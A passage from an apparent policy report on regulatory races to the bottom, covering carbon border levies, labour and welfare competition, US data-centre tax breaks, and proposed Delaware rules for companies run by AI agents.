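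Suppose making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide and permits cost €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Once the levy applies in full, an importer will owe €160 per tonne of steel, as much as a European steelmaker would pay for permits. If Turkey charges its own steelmakers €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, it collects €60 and the importer owes the remaining €100. Turkey can therefore collect money that Europe would otherwise receive, without making Turkish steel more expensive in Europe. The global minimum tax gives low-tax countries a similar reason to collect the top-up tax themselves.

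From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. The levy has applied to imports since January 1, 2026, but under changes the EU adopted in 2025, importers do not start buying certificates to cover them until February 2027. The changes also exempted companies that import less than 50 tonnes of most of these goods a year. This exempted about 90 percent of importers but kept about 99 percent of the emissions covered.

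The charge is still small because European producers get many of their permits free and importers receive a matching discount. The EU planned to withdraw 2.5 percent of these free permits in 2026 and the last of them in 2034. It is therefore too early to know whether the levy keeps production in Europe or leads other countries to charge for carbon.

Companies may also find ways around the levy. A foreign steelmaker with one clean mill and one dirty mill could send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without reducing its emissions. Or a manufacturer could turn the dirty steel into washing machines before shipping it to Europe. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the levy to many goods made largely of steel or aluminium, partly for this reason. European exporters face a different problem, because the levy does not apply to their competitors' sales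 outside Europe.

A levy like this suits carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, which gives Europe a stake in emissions from a Turkish mill. Lead from battery recycling mostly harms people near the plant, so American voters have less reason to demand a charge on it.

### Pollution rules and the four tests

Investment responds to environmental rules, but usually not by much. Companies moved some polluting production to counties with cleaner air and some abroad, and battery recyclers moved a lot, but most American factories stayed and polluted less. Governments also respond to one another, but there is little evidence that they do so by weakening their rules. The United States made its rules much stricter over the decades when the fear of pollution havens was strongest.

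A common floor had real support within the United States. In 1970 a House committee argued that national limits for new plants would stop states from competing for factories through lax rules, and Congress passed such limits. There is less agreement between countries. India and China have objected to the European levy. A poorer country may prefer a weaker standard than a rich one would choose even if no factory could move, in which case it would fail the fourth test without having joined a race.

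The lesson for AI-run enterprises depends on what they own. A software business gains nothing from a weak smoke limit, but the data centres it uses may, because they need a lot of power and some burn gas to produce it. An online business run by AI agents may have more in common with battery recycling, where both the raw material and the product were easy to ship, than with most of industry, which was harder to move.

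## Labour standards and welfare benefits

A clothing factory is easier to move than a smelter. It needs sewing machines, a rented building and a lot of cheap labour, so a costly labour law gives its owner more reason to leave than a smoke limit gives most manufacturers. If governments weaken protections to keep business, they are likely to do so in the labour laws of countries that make clothes. The pressure on welfare benefits is different, because a state with generous benefits may worry about poor people moving in as well as taxpayers moving out.

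### Whether countries copy one another's labour rights

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, examined whether a country weakens workers' rights when other countries do. They used Layna Mosley and Saika Uno's index, which covers 37 kinds of violation of the right to form unions, bargain and strike. The index scores law and practice separately and leaves out minimum wages and working conditions. Davies and Vadlamannati compared each country's score with the average of all the others, giving large economies more weight. Across 135 countries and 17 years, a country's score tended to rise and fall with that average.

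An earlier version, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011), gives the size of the effect for 148 countries, whose scores averaged about 26. When every other country's score fell by 1 point, a country's own score fell by about 0.4 points. If an outside event lowered every score by 1 point, the countries' reactions to one another would deepen the fall to about 1.7 points, where it would stop.

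Countries followed one another mainly in how they enforced the law. The effect on the laws themselves was not statistically significant when large economies were weighted more heavily. A government that repeals the right to strike attracts criticism abroad, but it may avoid criticism if it ignores the sacking of union organisers. Countries that had ratified the main international conventions on union rights had better laws but worse practices. Countries followed one another much more strongly where rights were already weak. When practices elsewhere in their own group worsened by a typical amount, practices worsened by 4.3 percent in countries with weak rights and by 0.8 percent in countries with stronger rights.

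The main doubt is that workers' rights were deteriorating in much of the world, and a shared cause could look like countries copying one another. Davies and Vadlamannati allowed for a steady worldwide trend. When they instead allowed for separate worldwide influences in each year, countries seemed to do the opposite of their rivals. They argue that this version is biased, because each country is compared with the average of the others, and leaving out a country with strong rights lowers that average. They have a point, but their finding still depends on the assumption that worldwide influences changed at a steady pace.

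Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, also objected that earlier studies mixed years when rivals' practices got worse with years when they improved, although a race to the bottom means following rivals down. They looked only at the years when rivals' practices got worse. They also measured rivalry more carefully, giving most weight to countries that exported similar products in large amounts. A shirt exporter such as Cambodia would then be expected to react more to China than to an oil exporter of the same size. They found no race in either of two samples, which together ran from 1985 to 2010. They also didn't find that countries waited for their rivals to improve rights before doing so themselves. But they studied competition for export sales, so countries may still have lowered their standards to compete for foreign investment.

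Mosley and Uno (2007), in *Racing to the bottom or climbing to the top?*, found that workers' rights in 90 developing countries were better where more foreign investment arrived and worse where trade competition was stronger. Im and McLaren (2021) suggest that investors might like strong labour rights because they may help produce a skilled workforce and may improve a company's image with customers. A government also has a reason to strengthen unions when employers are foreign, because the higher wages come partly out of foreign profits. Im and McLaren concluded that one cannot tell from theory whether globalisation raises or lowers labour standards, and their preliminary data showed no strong effect.

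Most of this research concerns union rights, and Janz and Messerschmidt warn against treating those as a measure of all labour protections. Foreign investors might accept unions and still avoid countries where dismissing workers is expensive.

### Dismissal rules and foreign investment

The evidence that capital responds is stronger for dismissal rules. Olney (2013), in *A race to the bottom?*, found that foreign investment rose when countries made it easier to dismiss workers, and that more mobile kinds of investment responded most. Countries also seemed to undercut one another's rules. The study covered 26 OECD members and measured investment by the sales of American companies' foreign affiliates.

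Kamata (2020), in *Labor Market Flexibility and Inward Foreign Direct Investment*, repeated the first part of this test on 51 countries from 1985 to 2015. The OECD scores the strictness of dismissal rules from 0 to 6. Kamata estimated that a country that lowered its score from the average of 2.2 to 2.0 could expect about 11 percent more foreign investment. This held mainly for countries that had joined the OECD by 1985. Elsewhere the link was doubtful, perhaps because companies invest in poorer countries for other reasons, or because strict rules matter little where nobody enforces them.

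The effect of labour rules on foreign investment also depends on where a plant sells its output. *Employment Protection and FDI Revisited*, a study of Swedish multinationals by Norbäck, Skedinger and Duanmu, found that companies set up fewer exporting affiliates in countries with stricter dismissal rules, and that those affiliates employed fewer people. Affiliates that sold only to local customers employed more people under strict rules. Companies can export from another country instead, but they have a reason to stay close to local customers.

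### Weaker labour law inside a fence

A government can try to attract exporters without weakening labour law for everyone by setting up an export processing zone, an area where factories producing for export get tax breaks and often looser rules.

In the example of East and West, when only 3 of each side's 6 points of business could move, East did better to keep a protection worth 4 points. If East instead drops the protection only in a zone that employs a quarter of its workers, its residents lose 1 point instead of 4, and East still gains 3 points of business from West. West has the same incentive. If both open zones, no business moves and each loses 1 point. Governments that would refuse to drop a protection for the whole country can therefore still enter a race to drop it in zones.

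A 1980 law let Bangladesh's government exempt export zones from ordinary legislation, and the first zone opened in Chittagong in 1983. The government kept unions out of the zones, although workers elsewhere had a legal right to form them. The US union federation AFL-CIO asked Washington to withdraw the lower tariffs it gave Bangladesh as a developing country. Under that threat, Bangladesh passed a law in 2004 that let zone workers elect committees and, from late 2006, form associations. But these could not join unions outside the zones, and strikes remained illegal for several more years.

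Workers in the zones have often been paid more than those in comparable factories outside, but they lacked an independent way to complain. A race to the bottom explains the exemption better than a change of opinion about unions does, because the government withheld union rights only where it was trying to attract foreign investors.

### The fear of becoming a welfare magnet

Most research on welfare competition comes from the United States, where each state set its own level of cash aid to poor families with children, mainly through Aid to Families with Dependent Children until 1996. The theory concerns the movement of recipients rather than companies. A state that pays more than its neighbours should attract poor families from them and have to raise taxes, so every state should pay less than it would if nobody could move.

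Using data from 1983 to 1994, Figlio, Kolpin and Reid (1998), in *Asymmetric Policy Interaction among Subnational Governments*, found that states responded much more strongly when their neighbours cut welfare benefits than when they raised them. For each dollar neighbouring states cut, a state cut its own benefits by between 77 cents and $1.02 in the simpler estimates. For each dollar neighbours added, it added no more than 17 cents, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Estimates that allowed for states reacting to one another at the same time put the response to cuts at around $1.50, but were much less precise.

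Figlio and colleagues checked whether benefits were simply falling everywhere by giving each state false neighbours, chosen at random or alphabetically, and repeating the analysis 500 times. On average, states changed their benefits by 13 cents for each dollar of change among the false neighbours, compared with 44 to 71 cents for real ones. Location therefore mattered, but they cautioned that their results did not imply a race to the bottom.

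In most of the benefit cuts in this research, states left the dollar amount unchanged while prices rose. They seldom reduced the amount itself. At 3 percent inflation, a benefit fixed at $400 a month loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years, and no legislator has to vote for a cut.

Berry, Fording and Hanson (2003), in *Reassessing the “Race to the Bottom” in State Welfare Policy*, found far less competition. Between 1961 and 1990, a state cut its benefit by only 6 cents in the first year for each dollar its neighbours cut, and by about 21 cents over five years. It cut 14 cents for each dollar that local monthly retail pay fell, perhaps to keep low-paid work more attractive than welfare. When Berry and colleagues left wages out, the apparent effect of neighbours nearly doubled, and they suspected that earlier studies had exaggerated competition by omitting wages. But Figlio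 and colleagues had also controlled for retail wages, so this cannot fully explain why the two studies' results differ. The studies also covered different years, and Berry and colleagues controlled for each state's benefit the year before.

In 1969, the US Supreme Court banned the waiting periods, usually a year, that many states imposed on newcomers before they could claim welfare. States that had used them then lowered benefits by about $16 a month, from an average of about $660 in 1995 prices. We would expect this if states feared attracting migrants who wanted higher benefits, but the cut was small, and a federal law that took effect the same summer may have caused some of it.

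Few poor families moved for higher benefits, and jobs and wages were a stronger draw. Berry and colleagues estimated that a state without a waiting period that paid 10 percent more than its neighbours could expect its poverty rate to rise by about 0.05 percentage points, or 5 people in every 10,000.

Legislators may still have believed that generous benefits attracted migrants. In a survey of the research, *Welfare Reform and the Race to the Bottom*, Brueckner (2000) found the evidence on migration mixed, but concluded that states did react to their neighbours and that worry about migrants was the most plausible reason. Luz Saavedra's study, published the same year, also found that states matched cuts about dollar for dollar, but Chernick and McGuire judged the influence of neighbours small or even uncertain. States probably did watch one another, but researchers have not settled how much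 this lowered benefits.

### Cash benefits after 1996

In 1996 the US Congress replaced Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a cash welfare programme, with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families. The new programme set work requirements and a five-year limit on benefits, and let states add tougher conditions. It also replaced federal matching funds with fixed block grants, so states bear the extra cost when more people claim.

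Suppose 100 families move to a state and each claims $5,000 a year. Under the old programme, the federal government paid a share of every extra dollar, sometimes as much as 80 percent. At a 60 percent share, the families would cost the state $200,000. Under the new programme, the federal government pays each state a fixed sum, known as a block grant, so the same families would cost the state $500,000. Brueckner thought the change was probably unwise because it gave states more reason to keep benefits low.

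The programme then shrank. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, 68 of every 100 poor families with children received cash aid in 1996, but only 21 did in 2020. States also became stricter about who could claim. *Was There a 'Race to the Bottom' After Welfare Reform?* (Burns 2012) reports that states' approval rate for applications fell by about 17 percent between 2000 and 2008, while their use of penalties to end payments nearly doubled. But states also became more generous to recipients who found work, letting them keep more of their earnings.

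Burns measured competition before and after the reform using the effective benefit, which is what states paid in practice after applying all their rules. When neighbours cut it by 10 percent, a state cut its own by about 8.5 percent in the years up to 1991, and by 9.3 percent after the reform. After allowing for each state's own past policy, Burns found little sign that states copied one another's maximum benefit, but they still seemed to copy the effective benefit and the rate at which they withdrew aid as earnings rose. As with labour rights, competition was easier to find in how officials applied the rules than in the maximum benefit.

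Competition probably explains only a modest part of the decline in benefits. States reacted to one another almost as strongly before the reform, and benefits had been losing value since the late 1980s. Congress also wrote the rules to reduce the number of people on welfare. The block grant did not rise with inflation, and states could spend it on other things, such as childcare.

The cost to local budgets can greatly affect welfare provision even without competition between jurisdictions. Fetter studied aid to the elderly in the 1930s, when some states made local governments pay part of the cost. The results suggest that if local governments had had to pay half in 1939, only 5 percent of elderly people would have received aid, instead of 22 percent.

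### Why open economies often have large welfare states

Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands trade heavily and have large welfare states, which is evidence against the idea that exposure to world markets erodes welfare. In 1978 the political scientist David Cameron compared 18 rich countries and found that government revenue had grown most as a share of the economy in those that traded most. The economist Dani Rodrik found in 1998 that the link between trade and large government also held in a sample of more than 100 countries.

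Rodrik's explanation, often called the compensation argument, is that trade exposes people to events abroad that they cannot control. If a foreign rival starts selling cheaper ships, a shipyard town may lose half its jobs in a year. Workers who face this risk want unemployment benefits and pensions, and a government that provides them can stay open to trade without a public backlash. Rodrik found that the link between trade and government spending was strongest in countries whose export and import prices swung the most, which supports the idea that the spending works as insurance.

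One objection is that small countries trade more because they cannot make everything at home, and also spend more on government because fewer people share the cost of a parliament or a road network. Alberto Alesina and Romain Wacziarg argued in 1998 that size explains much of the link for ordinary government spending, though it explains spending on benefits less well. A more important objection here is that most of the countries in Cameron's study traded openly but still limited the movement of capital across their borders. A Swedish shipyard that exported ships in 1970 could not easily move abroad. The growth of welfare states in that period is therefore weak evidence about what happens when capital can leave.

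The argument also depends on workers having power. They can vote out a government that leaves them unprotected, and they can shut a port or a car plant by striking. Employers who need trained and cooperative staff may also support benefits. If businesses needed few workers, people would keep their votes but lose much of the influence that comes from striking and from employers' need for staff.

### Floors and their enforcement

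Heintz (2019) describes competition over labour standards as a prisoner's dilemma that countries could escape by agreeing on common standards. Governments have tried this within countries, within the European Union and through trade agreements.

In the United States, Congress banned interstate trade in goods made with child labour in 1916, partly because states with strict laws complained of competition from the others. The Supreme Court struck the ban down two years later. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 restored it and added a national minimum wage, and the court upheld that law in 1941. The minimum rose to $7.25 an hour in 2009 and had not changed by 2025, when about 30 states had set a higher one. If fear of losing business had controlled these decisions, more states would have stayed at the national minimum.

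Europe's common minimum labour standards began as a response to job cuts at one company. In 1973 AKZO, a Dutch-German chemicals group, wanted to cut about 5,000 jobs. It compared the cost of dismissals in the countries where it had plants and made the cuts where they were cheapest. In 1975 the European Community adopted a directive, a law that member states must write into their own legislation, requiring employers to consult workers before mass dismissals. Later directives guaranteed four weeks of paid holiday and limited the average working week to 48 hours, though countries may let individual workers agree to more. Workers can rely on these rights in national courts, which makes the rights stronger than most international standards. But the EU treaties exclude pay and the right to strike from this kind of legislation, so governments can still compete on both.

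Labour clauses in trade agreements have a weaker record. In 2008 American and Guatemalan unions complained that Guatemala was violating its trade agreement with the United States by failing to enforce its labour laws. In 2017 a panel agreed that Guatemala had failed to enforce the law at several workplaces, but it ruled against the United States for not showing enough of an effect on trade. Trade penalties can also miss the industry responsible. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers, the United States suspended Bangladesh's lower tariffs, which had never covered most clothing, the country's main export.

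The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada works faster because it lets a government act against a single factory. The United States used this power in 2021, after officials of the existing union at a General Motors plant in Silao, Mexico, were accused of destroying ballots in a vote on the workers' contract. The plant risked losing its tariff-free access to the American market. Within a year, workers had rejected the contract, elected an independent union and won an 8.5 percent raise. The threat worked because the plant needed American customers, much as carmakers needed Californian ones.

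### Labour and welfare on the four tests

Investment responds to dismissal rules in rich countries, especially when a plant produces for export, but there is no good evidence that strong unions deter it. Differences in welfare benefits have very little effect on where poor families choose to live. Governments probably react to one another in both areas, and they seem more likely to follow cuts than increases. They mostly make these cuts by enforcing labour law less, letting inflation erode benefits or turning down more applicants, which voters are less likely to notice than a new law.

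Support for a common floor is uneven. American states and European countries accepted minimum standards on working hours, but poorer countries have resisted attempts to write labour standards into world trade rules, suspecting that rich countries want them as a way to keep out cheap imports. Before 1996, many American states asked for more freedom to set their own welfare rules, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each wanted to be generous and feared only that its neighbours would undercut it. Congress did, however, set a floor by requiring states to keep spending at least 75 percent of what they had spent in 1994.

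Among AI-run enterprises, Davis's hypothetical app-based employer of contractors would have the most to gain from lax enforcement of labour law. If its contractors worked online for customers abroad, it could hire them wherever labour inspectors were least active.

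## Tax breaks for AI data centres

Governments compete for the data centres that run AI models, but AI-run enterprises are still too small for them to court. Data centres are not AI-run enterprises, because human managers run the companies that own them, but any business run by AI agents depends on them. Data centres need a great deal of capital and very few workers, as a large AI-run enterprise might, so the competition for them suggests what governments will offer for capital that brings few jobs.

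In 2009 North Carolina and Virginia both wanted a new Apple data centre. When Apple seemed to prefer Virginia, North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple chose North Carolina. Virginia then exempted computer equipment from its sales tax to attract the next company. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a study for Georgia's state auditor, recounts this contest and reports that at least 37 states now offer data centres some incentive. Between 2012 and 2016, a third of states made it easier to qualify. Georgia did so in 2022 by cutting the number of jobs a data centre must create in the least populated counties from 20 to five.

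### What governments offer

The main incentive is usually a sales tax exemption. A company that buys $1 billion of servers in a state with a 6 percent tax saves $60 million, and it saves again when it replaces them, often within five years. Texas also exempts the electricity that data centres use, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Local governments may reduce property tax. Uptime Institute (2026), which advises the industry, lists favourable electricity prices among the other incentives.

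Some offers, such as faster permits or permission to build on land zoned for something else, cost the treasury nothing. Officials can also sign confidentiality agreements, which may keep residents from learning who wants to build and how much water and power the site will use. Washington State's governor wants to ban such agreements, as Robinson reports in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*.

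The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, argues that exempting business equipment is ordinary sales-tax treatment and not a subsidy. It says a sales tax should fall on what consumers buy, and that taxing a company's equipment as well taxes the same value twice. That argument applies equally to other businesses' equipment, such as a dentist's computers, but Georgia's data centre exemption requires an investment of at least $25 million.

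Other countries compete too. In February 2026 India's finance minister proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that use Indian data centres to sell cloud services worldwide. The companies would have to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, according to W.Media's *India offers tax holiday till 2047 to foreign cloud service providers* (2026). Lawyers said companies had feared India might tax their global income just for using a data centre there (Gulf Daily News' *Tax relief for foreign firms using local data centres*). So India was partly promising not to impose a new tax, which costs less than giving up one it already collects. Malaysia has offered data centre investors tax allowances on what they spend on buildings and equipment.

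### What the tax breaks cost

Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) shows how much tax operators saved and how many people they employed, though the operators supplied these figures and the state did not check them. Justice and Shepherd estimated both figures for Georgia. The table shows one year's lost revenue per permanent job.

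| State | Revenue given up in fiscal 2025 | Permanent jobs in data centres | Revenue given up per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $1.94 billion | 9,395 | $207,000 |
| Georgia | $474 million | 1,873 | $253,000 |

The Virginia figure includes local sales tax and the Georgia figure does not, so the two are not strictly comparable. Bloomberg Government reports that Texas gave up more than $1 billion in the same year, after first estimating $130 million. Costs like these can grow without a new vote, because the state loses revenue on every server a qualifying company buys.

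The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), a summary of Justice and Shepherd's study, gives a much lower cost of $42,646 per job, but it counts construction workers and people employed by suppliers and local shops. According to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, about 1,500 people may work on a site at the busiest point of construction. The building takes 12 to 18 months to finish and then needs about 50 full-time workers.

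Oversight of the tax breaks is often weak. In Texas, 138 data centres had qualified by July 2026, but the state had audited only 20 and found six of them non-compliant, as Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*. Good Jobs First, a group critical of business subsidies, found that at least 14 states did not disclose how much revenue they lost to data centres (Fortune, 2026).

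### The cost per job at one site

The Georgia auditors describe a representative three-building complex near Atlanta, worth more than $2 billion including equipment. It would normally owe $33.6 million a year in property tax. Local governments waive $5.9 million of that and collect the rest.

The sales tax saving has to be estimated. In Virginia, about two-thirds of data centre companies' investment goes on exempt equipment. If the Georgia complex has $1.4 billion of such equipment, the state's 4 percent sales tax on it would have been $56 million, or $11.2 million a year over five years. Adding the property tax saving brings the total to $17.1 million a year, or $114,000 per job if each building has 50 workers. Georgia law would require only 25 jobs at a site like this one, which would raise the annual cost to $684,000 per job.

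Jobs are a poor measure of what the complex contributes, however, because it still pays about $27.8 million a year in property tax, more than it saves through tax breaks. "These are not job generators — these are real estate tax generators," the property expert Lynn McKee says in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026). On that view, a county would be foolish to waive much of the tax. In Virginia's Loudoun County, data centres provide 40 percent of tax revenue, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*.

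State governments gain less from data centres than counties do. JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, estimated that the state recovers about 48 cents in other taxes for each dollar it gives up, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The state's Department of Taxation puts the return at $1.70, but about two-thirds of the revenue it counts goes to local governments.

### Whether companies would have come anyway

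A tax break is worth much less to a jurisdiction if the company would have built there anyway. *'But For' Percentages* (Bartik, 2018) reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies of business incentives in general. It concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the firms that receive it, and that many studies overstate the effect.

Estimates for data centres vary more widely. In 2019 JLARC estimated that 90 percent of data centre investment in Virginia depended on the state's tax exemption. Georgia's evaluators used that figure in 2022 because they had little data. In 2025 Justice and Shepherd used records on 34 data centres and a national database to compare states over time, controlling for electricity prices and wages, and estimated the share at 30 percent. Their estimate is also rough, because they had to infer employment at most sites from floor area,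 but it rests on better evidence than the 90 percent figure it replaced.

The next table applies different shares to ten complexes like the one near Atlanta. The state lost sales tax only on complexes that would have come without the exemption, because the others would have made no purchases there to tax.

| Complexes attracted by the exemption | State sales tax lost on the others | Local property tax gained over five years |
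|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | $56 million | $1.25 billion |
| 3 of 10 | $392 million | $417 million |
| 1 of 10 | $504 million | $139 million |

If the exemption causes 90 percent of data centre investment, as JLARC estimated, it is a bargain. At Georgia's estimate of 30 percent, the state's loss and the counties' gain almost cancel out, before counting the cost of roads and power lines. At 10 percent, which is within Bartik's range, the exemption loses a lot of money. Any complex that Georgia attracts might otherwise have gone to Tennessee, so the country as a whole gains less than Georgia does.

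Bartik's range may be too low for projects this big. In *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives*, Slattery and Zidar (2020) found mixed evidence, but they cite earlier work by Slattery in which subsidies influenced where the largest establishments went. They found some direct employment gains from attracting a firm but no strong evidence of wider local economic growth.

Even when a subsidy attracts a company, the company may keep most of the benefit. *Bidding for Firms* (Slattery, 2025) treats the competition between states as an auction. Suppose a plant is worth $100 million to Ohio and $95 million to Indiana, and the company likes both places equally. Indiana drops out when the bidding passes $95 million, so Ohio wins the plant but keeps only about $5 million of the benefit. Competition can raise total welfare by steering firms to the places that value them most, but Slattery estimates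 that the gain is less than 5 percent compared with a ban on subsidies, and that firms receive all of it.

### What ties a data centre to a place

Electricity makes up about three-quarters of a typical data centre's operating expenses, according to Justice and Shepherd. Companies first rule out places with a high risk of floods or earthquakes, then look for power, fibre-optic cables and roads, and usually consider tax breaks only once they have a short list. A company can therefore choose between two suitable counties because of a tax break, but it won't build in a county without power. JLARC notes that much of Virginia's poor southwest lacks the large, flat sites and the electricity that companies need. Remote areas have a better chance of attracting centres that train AI models, because these don't have to be near customers.

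The think tank Brookings also finds that power, land and fibre matter more than tax breaks, though tax breaks may matter more for colocation centres, which rent space to many customers and add the fewest jobs. American export rules also limit tax competition between countries, because they restrict who can buy the most advanced AI chips, and a country that cannot get the chips gains little from offering a tax holiday.

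A company cannot move a data centre once it is built, although the computing work inside may be easier to move. Like the owner of an oil pipeline, the company has to worry that the government will raise taxes later. Industry representatives told Justice and Shepherd that an exemption's expiry date is among its most important features.

### States that changed course

In 2026, at least 28 of the 38 states with data centre tax incentives considered bills to end or shrink them, according to E&E News. Arizona froze its sales tax exemption through 2029 (Priest 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*). Pennsylvania's legislature passed a repeal in late June (Corbley 2026, *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them*). Ohio's governor suspended the state's exemption. Washington had already ended its tax break on replacement servers and may end the rest.

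Virginia, the leading state for data centres, has found it hard to end its tax exemption for them. Its legislature adjourned without a budget because of a dispute over the exemption. In June it kept the exemption but introduced the country's first statewide tax on data centres' electricity use, according to Taylor's *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (2026). In 2024, Georgia's governor vetoed a pause in that state's exemption.

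Lost revenue was only part of the reason. JLARC found that data centres were paying their share of current electricity costs, but that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Virginia household's bill by 2040, before inflation. The share of Virginia voters who said they would be comfortable with a data centre in their community fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent by 2026, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group.

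### The votes of November 3, 2026

Voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres that day and sided against data centres in 40. They approved 27 measures to limit or oppose data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They also defeated 13 measures that favoured data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for new developments. Nine of the 40 results were not binding.

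These towns are not a random sample, since a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where a project has already caused a fight. But opposition extends beyond them. Ohio held 21 of the votes, and in an October poll 71 percent of people across the state favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

A local ban on data centres may just move construction to the next town. After Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the land and power they used, developers built many across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor. Singapore later began approving a limited number again. In the United States, a company that cannot build in one Ohio town can look in hundreds of others, and it may end up where residents are poorer or less organised.

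A ban also protects residents from only some of the harms. It keeps the noise away, but if the company builds in the next county on the same grid, residents' electricity bills may still rise, and the town gets none of the property tax. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) names utility costs and pollution as the main grievances. State regulators can do more about electricity prices than a town can.

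Bans can still weaken the race among the places that remain. In the auction between Ohio and Indiana, suppose Indiana bans data centres and the next-best bidder is Kentucky, which values the plant at $60 million. Ohio can now win with a subsidy of just over $60 million and keep almost $40 million of the benefit. As more places refuse, the willing ones can offer smaller subsidies and attach conditions. Voters in Perry, Ohio, for example, required developers of the largest data centres to give the community financial guarantees to qualify for certain tax breaks.

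### Lost revenue and lost protections

Tax breaks influence where companies build data centres, but probably in a minority of cases and mostly among places that already have power and land. Governments respond to their rivals, as Virginia did after it lost an Apple data centre. For more than a decade they mostly did so by offering larger tax breaks or easier conditions, but several reversed direction in 2026.

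The evidence that states would prefer a common floor is mixed. Slattery's results suggest that states would lose little if they all stopped offering subsidies. But Arizona froze its exemption without waiting for its neighbours, which a state in a prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to do. Arizona may have concluded that the exemption was a bad deal whatever other states did. In that case, bad forecasts and secrecy explain some of the tax breaks better than a race does.

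The competition has cost residents mainly tax revenue. Justice and Shepherd calculate that the $474 million Georgia gave up in 2025 could have paid for nearly 8,000 public sector jobs, and more than half of the state's spending goes to education. That is a loss to public services, though it does not mean Georgia cut a particular benefit to pay for data centres.

Protections have suffered less, and mostly in local planning and public oversight. A third of Virginia's data centres are near homes, in some cases because officials rezoned land for them. Confidentiality agreements make it harder for residents to object in time. Virginia has kept its limits on when data centres can run their diesel generators. Labour law has hardly been a factor, since data centres employ so few people.

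## Proposed laws for companies run by AI in Delaware and Argentina

States use tax breaks to compete for data centres, but company law determines whether the AI agents running in them may manage a business. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) argues that no government could prevent software from doing so. Delaware and Argentina have since drafted laws that would allow it, while a few US states have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person.

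### Whether software can already control a company

LoPucki argues that software can already control a company under existing law. If one state objects, the company can quickly get a charter in another. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they charter, so they can't tell which ones have no human in charge. States want the chartering fees, so they compete by regulating less, until there is "no meaningful regulation at all."

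In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern described how software could take control of a company. A founder sets up a limited liability company (LLC), signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a program decides, and then gives up ownership. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, but only the program directs it. LoPucki expected criminals to benefit most, because no one can arrest or imprison a program.

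It is doubtful that a founder can legally leave a company to an AI agent, because Delaware normally dissolves an LLC that has no owners left and requires a corporation's directors to be human. A court might also refuse to enforce an agreement designed to leave nobody responsible. But the founder can get nearly the same result by staying on as owner and letting the agent decide everything, much as Andon Labs does with Luna. So software can already run a company in practice, though the company probably still needs a human or a human-owned company as its owner.

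LoPucki was right that companies can move their charters cheaply, as Tesla and others have shown. LoPucki's point about hidden owners also still applies. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most companies to tell the Treasury which people owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

The last step is the weakest, because other states can still apply their own consumer and labour laws to business done within their borders. LoPucki responds that charter law also determines who may control a company and what the public can learn about it. For example, a Californian might win a case against an anonymous company under California law but be unable to find anyone to collect from.

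In 2023, a federal court in California fined Ooki DAO, a group that ran a trading platform through software and had no charter anywhere, and ordered its website shut down. Nobody had appeared in court to defend it. The regulator won without a chartering state's help, but collecting such a fine is harder than winning the order.

### What Delaware's draft would allow

In June 2026, a Delaware committee proposed a law that would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Under the draft, prepared for the Delaware General Assembly as *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), each AIC would have a single owner, called its member, and an AI agent as its manager. The agent would work "without routine human supervision or intervention", so an AIC would be an AI-run enterprise in the sense used here.

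The agent would have to keep a signed record of everything it did. If the company lost its agent, the owner would have to run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days. The draft also presumes that an agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and design, and that it intends the foreseeable results of its actions. Fraud cases often depend on what someone knew or intended, and under this presumption a cheated customer would not have to prove what went on inside a language model.

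AICs would exist only as part of a supervised trial, known as a regulatory sandbox. The programme would last 30 months, and each company would have up to 24 months to complete its test. The law would expire three years after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

Two definitions limit who could take part in the trial. Only an organisation formed under Delaware law could apply, so a person who wanted to own an AIC would first have to set up an ordinary Delaware company. An AIC could test its business only with a "counterparty", a term that covers organisations, such as a supermarket chain buying software, but not individuals, such as a passer-by buying a candle from Luna.

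Before dealing with a customer, an AIC would have to disclose that it was part of a temporary test, that Delaware did not endorse it and that the law limited its owner's liability. By going ahead, the customer would accept Delaware's Court of Chancery as the only place to settle a dispute.

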